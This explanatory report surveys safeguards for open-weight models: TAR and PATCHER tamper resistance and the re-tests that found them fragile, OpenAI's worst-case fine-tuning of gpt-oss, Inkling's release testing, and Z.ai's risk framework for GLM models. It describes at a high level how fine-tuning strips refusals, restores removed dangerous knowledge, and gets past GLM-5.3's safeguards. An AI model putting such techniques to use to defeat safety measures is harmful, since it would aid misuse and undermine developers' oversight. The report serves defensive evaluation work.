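3. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attack would have gone worse.
4. Work out how to change the original weights so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
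5. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

The third step is difficult because calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would carry through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take far too much computation. TAR instead calculates which change would make the attacked copy worse and applies it to the original, on the assumption that it will have a similar effect there.

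Formally, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that results when a simulated attacker fine-tunes θ.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- D_TR is a sample of text on the dangerous subject, and D_retain is a sample of ordinary text.
- L_TR is the safety loss, which is low if the attacked model still can't predict the dangerous text.
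- L_retain is the loss for ordinary ability. It is low if the model predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as it did before this training.
- λ_TR and λ_retain are numbers the developer chooses to set how much each loss counts.

The choice of safety loss mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded errors by the attacked model, it made enormous errors for the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words, worked better, and eventually the simulated attacks failed from beginning to end.

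### The cost in ordinary ability

A developer can make a model more resistant to harmful retraining by giving up some of its usefulness. Suppose training could produce either of two sets of weights. The first has a safety loss of 0.5 and an ordinary loss of 1.0, and the second has 0.2 and 1.8. If both losses count equally, the totals are 1.5 and 2.0, so training favours the first set. If the safety loss counts four times as much, the totals are 3.0 and 2.6, so training favours the second, which resists attack better but is worse at ordinary tasks.

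These figures are invented, but Tamirisa and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised λ_TR from 1 to 4 and kept λ_retain at 1. The model's average score after attacks on the dangerous biology questions fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, and its score on a broad test of other knowledge fell from 62.5% to 54.7%. They chose the higher setting for biology.

### The original tests

The researchers ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model, most of them 500 steps long. They tested its dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%. Deep Ignorance later used a shortened version of this question set.

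| Safeguard | Other knowledge, before attacks | Dangerous biology, before attacks | Dangerous biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (RMU method) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Unlearning (LLMU method) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Both unlearning methods looked successful until someone fine-tuned the model. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, and its average scores after attack were even closer to guessing in chemistry (27.1%) and hacking (28.6%). The hacking result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model only had to answer questions about hacking, not break into anything.

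TAR also allowed some harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the biology model on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its dangerous knowledge barely increased. But they warned that a user whose harmless data included some of the restricted subject could end up with a poor model. A hospital that fine-tunes on its own records might have trouble telling whether this warning applied to it.

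A separate version of TAR, designed to preserve the model's refusals, was much less successful. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

The averages in the table also overstate how well any safeguard would hold up against an attacker, who needs only one method that works. If 25 attacks left a model at 25% and one restored it to 70%, the average would be below 27%. Tamirisa and colleagues did report results for each attack, and acknowledged that TAR resisted some kinds less reliably than others.

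### What the re-tests found

The first version of the paper had claimed more, including resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. It used the developers' released models and considered only fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to resist.

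Both were much weaker than their developers had reported. The researchers ran three of TAR's original tests five times each. The published results were within the range they observed, but in the attacker's best run of each test, the model's score on the dangerous biology questions recovered to more than 60%, close to its score before TAR. Small changes to the test conditions made the recovery more consistent.

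This variation matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who runs it once will probably see it fail and may conclude that the safeguard works.

Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original tests had missed. TAR reduced the biology model's score on school-level maths problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, with the share rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one set. A lab that released this model would be releasing one that was safer in one area, but less safe in others and much less useful overall.

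Tamirisa and colleagues then found two mistakes in their work. Some of the restricted biology was in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and a software bug had made their tests more similar to the training than intended. They retrained the models, re-ran the tests and reduced the resistance they claimed from thousands of steps to hundreds. They still claimed consistent resistance for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but agreed that it varied at 1,000. The results in the table come from this corrected version.

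### Resistance to which attacks?

A developer can't test every possible attack, so its results from testing 26 may not hold for the method an attacker chooses after seeing the finished model.

TAR's protection depended closely on the attacks used in its training. One type of attack defeated an early version, restoring its score to 58.7%. After the team added that type to the training, the score after the same attack was only 29.7%. The average across all 26 attacks also improved, so the model had learned something more general, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a type of attack the team hadn't thought of.

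Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe their safeguards as precisely as makers describe burglar-resistant safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the safe can do and doesn't expect it to stay shut forever. The researchers add that a modest safeguard can still be useful, for instance by stopping honest users from removing protections by accident.

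### Newer defences and harder tests

Independent testing has since become more systematic. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. It scored each attacked model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test, because a model that answers every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

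For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened, including one with TAR. This is strong evidence against relying on any of these defences to preserve refusals. It is weaker evidence about TAR's main purpose, keeping knowledge restricted, which the tests didn't measure.

TAR also takes a lot of compute to scale up because it simulates a new attack before each change to the weights. PATCHER, a method introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates a longer attack and records the total change the attack makes to the weights. The developer then reuses that change over many training steps, teaching the model to respond safely even with the change added. This makes it practical to train against much longer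 attacks.

PATCHER's developers report that it reduced successful harmful requests by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method. Those figures come from attacks that used one of three sets of harmful training examples. With another set, 71.4% of harmful requests on one test still succeeded, compared with 76.1% for a model with ordinary safety training, a reduction of about 6%. The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the largest open models. In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. PATCHER is promising, but it needs the kind of outside re-test that TAR received.

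Many newer methods have been hard to re-test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) notes that several were said to improve on TAR and RepNoise, but none had a public model for a fair comparison. It adds that fine-tuning could still defeat all of them.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to get around its safeguards without changing its weights, and with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires. A model could therefore pass every retraining test and still offer little protection against misuse.

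### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues report that defences hold up much less well in outside tests than their developers claim. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

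Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, running the defences for longer or starting them during pretraining. Researchers could also study models that never learned a subject, such as those trained on filtered data, and try to make a model trained to forget that subject resemble them internally. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that later training may never completely remove some kinds of knowledge. If so, a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to withhold the weights or start again with different data.

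Another open problem is that models can increasingly search the web, so an unlearned model might find the kind of text that the Deep Ignorance team supplied in its prompts. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might be worse at finding and using the right material. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

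Researchers also disagree about how to measure resistance. They can count training steps, examples, computing time or human effort, and a safeguard that looks strong on one measure may look weak on another. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### What would count as success

A more useful evaluation would compare the attacker's total cost with the cost of getting the same ability elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues compared their model with one trained from scratch, which made sense when there were few alternatives. An attacker in 2026 can choose from many open-weight models and will use whichever is cheapest to adapt for their purpose.

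Tamper resistance is most valuable in a model that is ahead of every other open one, and it loses value as unprotected models catch up. Suppose retraining an unprotected model for harm costs $200, and a safeguard raises this to $20,000. If the attacker can get the same ability from another source for $5,000, the safeguard adds only $4,800 to the attacker's costs, and making it twice as strong would add nothing more. If a rival lab has published an equally capable model without the safeguard, the safeguard adds nothing.

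The estimate should include the cost of failed attempts, expert help and data collection, as well as chip rental. It should also count an attack as successful only if the retrained model is still capable enough to use. Even then, it covers only the first attacker's cost, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download for almost nothing. A high cost therefore protects best against attackers who work alone and keep the results to themselves, while in a community that shares altered models it mostly delays the first success.

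A lab could report how well its model resists harmful retraining by stating how much of the dangerous ability a skilled team recovered with a given budget, dataset and number of weeks. To do that, it would have to attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

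## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing the worst version before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible to see how far a capable attacker could get. This kind of test is called worst-case fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, did a similar study of Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. In deciding to publish, both companies relied heavily on the argument that comparable models were already available.

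### What a refusal hides

Developers of open models had usually estimated misuse risk by counting how often a model refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the version the lab releases, which a determined attacker will change.

A lab that tests only the released version of a model may measure the model's refusals and learn nothing about what it knows. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version that OpenAI had trained toward harm scored higher than the experts.

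Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the shipped model lacks, sometimes by accident. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for general science or security work may also make it more dangerous.

### The simulated attacker

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

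That is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training took 2.1 million hours of chip time. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $8.4 million, so the imagined attacker could spend a sizeable fraction of the original cost on retraining. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which outsiders don't have.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help toward making a known biological threat. OpenAI trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for hacking. It left out self-improvement because the model was far below High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI didn't run the test on gpt-oss-20b,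 a smaller model released at the same time.

The team found it could remove nearly all of the model's refusals without damaging its general abilities. It then trained the biology copy on specialist material and web browsing, and the hacking copy on 264 puzzles from security competitions. The paper describes the training only in outline, and OpenAI kept the altered models private.

### Biology

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with leading open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

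| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | 20% | Higher | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Lower | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
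| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three tests. The one-point lead is doubtful, because the model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

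The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI trained only its own model toward harm, and the other models would have scored higher if they had been trained that way too. When OpenAI compared the models as released and without browsing, on most tests another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss.

The comparison with experts is harder to interpret, because whether the models reached expert level depends on which expert score OpenAI uses. On practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, which would place a person in the top fifth of the experts. None reached 80%, the score for the experts' most common answer to each question.

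### Hacking

Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles its score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from beginning to end, and no model managed this without help.

An attacker can try more than once. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably alert its owners.

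The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the team gained nothing on them by removing refusals. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. This is reassuring only for now, because developers are trying to fix the same weaknesses to make models better at ordinary work.

### A filter with no visible effect

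OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with less success than the Deep Ignorance team. It reused filters from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. To check the effect, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

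Halving the material on a subject is very different from leaving it out, because a model can learn many of the same facts from the half that remains. The two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than Deep Ignorance's comparison of models with the same design. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little by restoring the missing data, because its absence made so little difference. But they didn't try restoring it, and they list this among the ways their study might have underestimated the worst case.

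### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outsiders to review its method: SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

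Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR (2025) explains that o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI re-ran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also gave the biology copy more practice at finding errors in lab procedures and added TroubleshootingBench, a similar test whose material wasn't online.

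OpenAI kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, despite a proposal to drop it, because no other test gave the same information. It also declined to repeat every test with software that generates several attempts and picks the best, since partial trials suggested the gains would be small.

METR's most important request was that OpenAI state clearly what results would make a model High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High.

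The review was also narrow, because METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says this did not change its conclusions.

### The decision to publish

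OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered models were below High in both areas. This was a judgement about absolute risk, or how dangerous the models were in themselves. OpenAI also argued that the marginal risk was small, because existing open models nearly matched gpt-oss in biology. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the company delayed the release in July for more safety testing. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

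Rival models released during the testing strengthened OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss would add little marginal risk. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which did somewhat worse on SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and the model card cites them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These releases lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk without making the model itself any safer.

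OpenAI can't recall the weights, which people have downloaded millions of times. The model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so hardware costs limit misuse much less than they do with the largest open models. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since the release. OpenAI had assumed in its test that people would remove the refusals, so these versions show that the assumption was realistic and don't discredit the decision to release the model.

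### Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that can process text, images and audio. The company acknowledges that stronger open and closed models exist. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation instead of trying to top the rankings. Customers can fine-tune Inkling on its service, Tinker. An attacker would also use fine-tuning, so the company has an obvious reason to study what fine-tuning can do to the model.

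Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- Internal tests measured what Inkling knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered other misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar.
- Four outside organisations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on behaviour, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
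- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the model's worst-case abilities.

Inkling performed similarly to other open models on the internal tests. The company also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

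The outside testing covered more subjects than the review of gpt-oss, which focused on OpenAI's method for biology and hacking. But Thinking Machines published this account of its reasoning on 31 July, 16 days after it released the weights, so readers who found a flaw in the argument could influence only the next release.

Inkling also scored 78% on a test of whether models refuse requests related to weapons and violence, compared with 36% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That result applies only to the unmodified model. At launch, Thinking Machines said it was still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affected the model's safety behaviour.

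### Is the ecosystem ready?

Thinking Machines argues that the safety of a release depends on both the model and the surrounding ecosystem, meaning the organisations that attackers might target and the people who build defences for them. That ecosystem is better prepared if organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and if researchers have developed ways to use AI for defence on a large scale.

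Defenders need capable models to prepare, but wider access also lets in more potential attackers. The company therefore suggests a staged release, with options such as a monitored service, fine-tuning on its own servers and access for vetted defenders. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to use what it learns in the next decision. A model it holds back now might be safe to publish later, once defences have improved.

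Offering hosted fine-tuning first would let the company see what people train the model to do before it releases the weights. A careful attacker, though, would probably avoid the monitored service and wait for the weights. Thinking Machines skipped this stage with Inkling, offering the weights and the fine-tuning service on the same day. It had less need for the stage because Inkling wasn't a frontier model.

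The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. For hacking, a lab could measure how quickly organisations install security updates or how often they detect simulated attacks. Readiness for a biological attack depends on measures such as vaccines and disease surveillance, which take years to develop and which an AI company can do little about. Publishing the weights also needs much stronger evidence than the earlier steps, because those can be reversed.

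### Does a small increase matter?

The marginal-risk argument assumes that models with similar scores are similarly useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or run, and in how often they make things up.

It also assumes that tests can detect a meaningful increase. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a lab could honestly report no significant difference even when a real difference existed.

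Even if every comparison were accurate, a series of small increases could add up to a large one. Suppose ten labs each release a model that is 5% more dangerous than the one before, and each lab considers the increase acceptable because it compares its model with the latest one available. The tenth model is about 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no lab approved an increase of more than 5%. If the labs had agreed never to go more than 20% above the starting point, they would have had to stop before the fourth release.

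Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, saying developers should also consider absolute risk because successive open releases could reach High or even the more serious "Critical" level without any single large jump. OpenAI considered absolute risk when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High. Thinking Machines says it based its decision on Inkling mainly on how much risk the model added beyond that of existing open models.

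The obvious remedy is a fixed limit on absolute risk, which matters more as models improve. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. If the existing risk is too high, even a small increase is hard to justify.

Supporters of open release reply that when equivalents exist, withholding a model does little to stop attackers, who will download another, and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Equivalents also appear quickly. Özcan and colleagues describe how DeepSeek matched OpenAI in early 2025, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, and came close again with an update soon afterwards.

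This reply is convincing for a model that is no better than several others, as Thinking Machines says of Inkling. It is less convincing when a model leads other open models in a dangerous skill, as gpt-oss did on TroubleshootingBench, because attackers then have no equal substitute and even a few months' delay could help defenders. The reply also cannot justify the whole series of releases, since the equivalent models are available only because other labs released them.

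Open models also help developers build later ones. According to Axios, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A release can therefore make later models more capable, as well as raise the baseline their developers judge them against.

### What the tests miss

Some people could go further than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives an example that OpenAI's scenario didn't cover, in which a biology start-up does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have good intentions, but anyone who downloaded its model could start from a more dangerous version than the one OpenAI tested. A government could also spend far more than OpenAI assumed.

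Released weights stay the same, but the software around them keeps improving. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave their models fairly simple tools, and they cite research in which systems that divide a task among several AI agents performed better. Such software might reduce some of the failures that limited gpt-oss in the hacking tests, like losing track of time or giving up too soon. A test from August 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with the same weights a year later.

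Attackers can also combine models. OpenAI notes in its model card that gpt-oss can process only text, which limits its usefulness for laboratory work that depends on images. An attacker could get around that by using a second model, such as the open model Inkling, to describe the images. Testing each model separately would miss what they can do together.

The result also depends on how hard the lab tries to create a dangerous version. A half-hearted attempt will produce a reassuring result, and the public may not be able to tell that the lab held back. OpenAI reduced this problem by using its strongest methods and inviting criticism, but it still chose the tests, set the thresholds and made the decision. Thinking Machines also made the final judgement about its own model, and its business benefits from having a widely used model to customise. Transformer points out that developers make these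 decisions without shared standards.

An independent team could do the harmful training itself, with its own budget and full access to the model. That would be expensive and would give another organisation a dangerous model to protect. As a cheaper improvement, METR suggests that developers publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model.

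## GLM and Z.ai: a risk framework for a frontier open-weight lab

In 2026 Z.ai helped write a public framework for deciding whether to release an open-weight model. METR wants developers to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model too dangerous, but this framework contains no numerical thresholds. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

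Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Anyone can download it under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that forbids no particular use. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai did not disclose the training data or the methods specific to this model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, seven points ahead of the next-best open-weight models, Willison reports.

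### How GLM-5.2 performed in outside tests

According to The Next Web, SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking and biology capabilities were only a few months behind those of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

AISI measured the lag in hacking more precisely. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also placed it in a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. There it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show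 how the model would do against a well-protected company.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, earned 57.2% with its outer filters switched off.

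SaferAI and CAISI got different results on refusals. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added publicly known tricks to get around refusals. The model refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated bad intent. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The wording of the tasks may explain much of the difference, since a request without a stated motive could come from a security researcher. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

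### What the framework contains

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted an existing framework to models whose developers can't monitor users or withdraw a release. They work for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that specialises in AI safety. Concordia had written the existing framework, known as Framework 2.0, with the Shanghai AI Lab. The new one has the same six stages:

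1. Risk identification lists the ways in which a release could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. Risk thresholds set the limits of acceptable risk.
3. Risk analysis tests whether the model has reached those limits.
4. Risk evaluation places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation reduces the remaining risk.
6. Risk governance assigns responsibility and lets outsiders check the work.

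A red line is an outcome that the developer must not allow. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safety measures. Tse and colleagues take both kinds of line from Framework 2.0, then use four dimensions to judge how much more cautious an open release should be:

- The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply.
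- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with a developer's skills and computing power.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, including after a well-resourced attacker has retrained it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for DNA.

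A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they don't specify how much lower. METR's objection to OpenAI's holistic judgement of gpt-oss applies here too, because two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

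Resilience is particularly hard to use. Tse and colleagues note that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only in the well-prepared ones. Suppose hospitals in one country repair a newly found flaw within a week, while hospitals in another take six months. An attacker anywhere can download the model and target the slower hospitals, so the developer should judge the release by how well those hospitals would cope.

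### From training to release

Tse and colleagues ask that, before development, developers select training data carefully and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They cite research finding that this difference in danger grows with model size, which makes the choice of size partly a safety decision. They consider data filtering one of the most durable safeguards but, like the Deep Ignorance team, want developers to combine it with others.

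Before release, the developer should retrain a copy of the model for harm to test how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give auditors full access to the weights. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the training, the tools the model can use or how it releases the model. The amount of testing depends on how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

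This sliding scale could relax the checks for the wrong reason. If a closed lab released a much stronger model the week before an open model came out, the open model would be further behind and might qualify for lighter testing, even though it would be no less useful to a criminal.

The test results place a model in the green, yellow or red zone. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that outsiders have retrained for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. The developer should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone and suspend it in the red zone.

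After release, a developer can look for indirect signs of misuse, such as altered copies on hosting sites or abuse of similar hosted models. It can also put hidden marks in the weights to help trace copies, though people can remove the marks with some effort. If it later decides that a published model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only help others protect themselves.

The framework gives no particular person or committee the power to halt a release. It doesn't specify who decides that a model has crossed a red line or who could overrule that decision, whereas Meta's framework names the two executives who decide. Tse and colleagues leave risk committees and review boards mainly to Framework 2.0. They mention restrictions on development in passing, but their instructions for the red zone cover only the release, so a dangerous project could continue until the model was finished.

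### Applying it to GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 before this framework existed, so nobody can fault the company for not following it. The model is still useful for testing whether an outsider could apply the framework using public information.

| What the framework requires | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially | Who runs the model, where and with which tools |
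| Threat source | Anyone with suitable chips can run or modify it | How many hostile groups have the skill and equipment to retrain it |
| Enabling capability | Tests of the released model by AISI, CAISI, SaferAI and Irregular | A worst-case fine-tuning result, and what Z.ai left out of the training data |
| Societal resilience | AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking | How much of that time defenders need to repair their systems |
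| Marginal risk | CAISI's judgement that it was probably the best open model at hacking when released | A comparison after retraining both GLM-5.2 and its rivals for harm |

Z.ai could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but CAISI found that the company had reported no results of its own for hacking ability or safeguards.

The lack of a retraining test matters less for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.2 refused so few of the practical hacking tasks that testers probably saw most of what it could do. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models, because it didn't optimise the tests for them. Extra training had also barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, though the result might be different for a much larger model. In biology, GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions, which it might have been able to answer.

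On this evidence, yellow looks like the right zone for hacking. GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of every other open model, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to build attacks. Someone else could reasonably choose green, because stronger closed models already existed and defenders could also use GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did in July. The framework has no rule for deciding between the two.

### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

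Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. On 14 August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai then offered wider access through its hosted service before publishing the weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia works with Z.ai, so the researcher isn't neutral, but one earlier example would disprove the claim.

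Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and it seems to offer little protection even against people who don't modify them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

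Two weeks is enough time to run tests and warn partners, but it is much less useful for repairing software worldwide. Epoch AI later listed the study in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent approach with Z.ai's temporary one.

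Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as a practical example of choosing the right form of access. Staging is a measure for yellow models, and its controls end when the developer publishes the weights. By then, the model should be green, meaning its risk is acceptable even if someone retrains it for harm. The release exposes a gap in the framework, which doesn't specify what test results would justify moving a model from the yellow zone to the green zone. A lab could therefore treat the end of a waiting period as proof that the model is safe.

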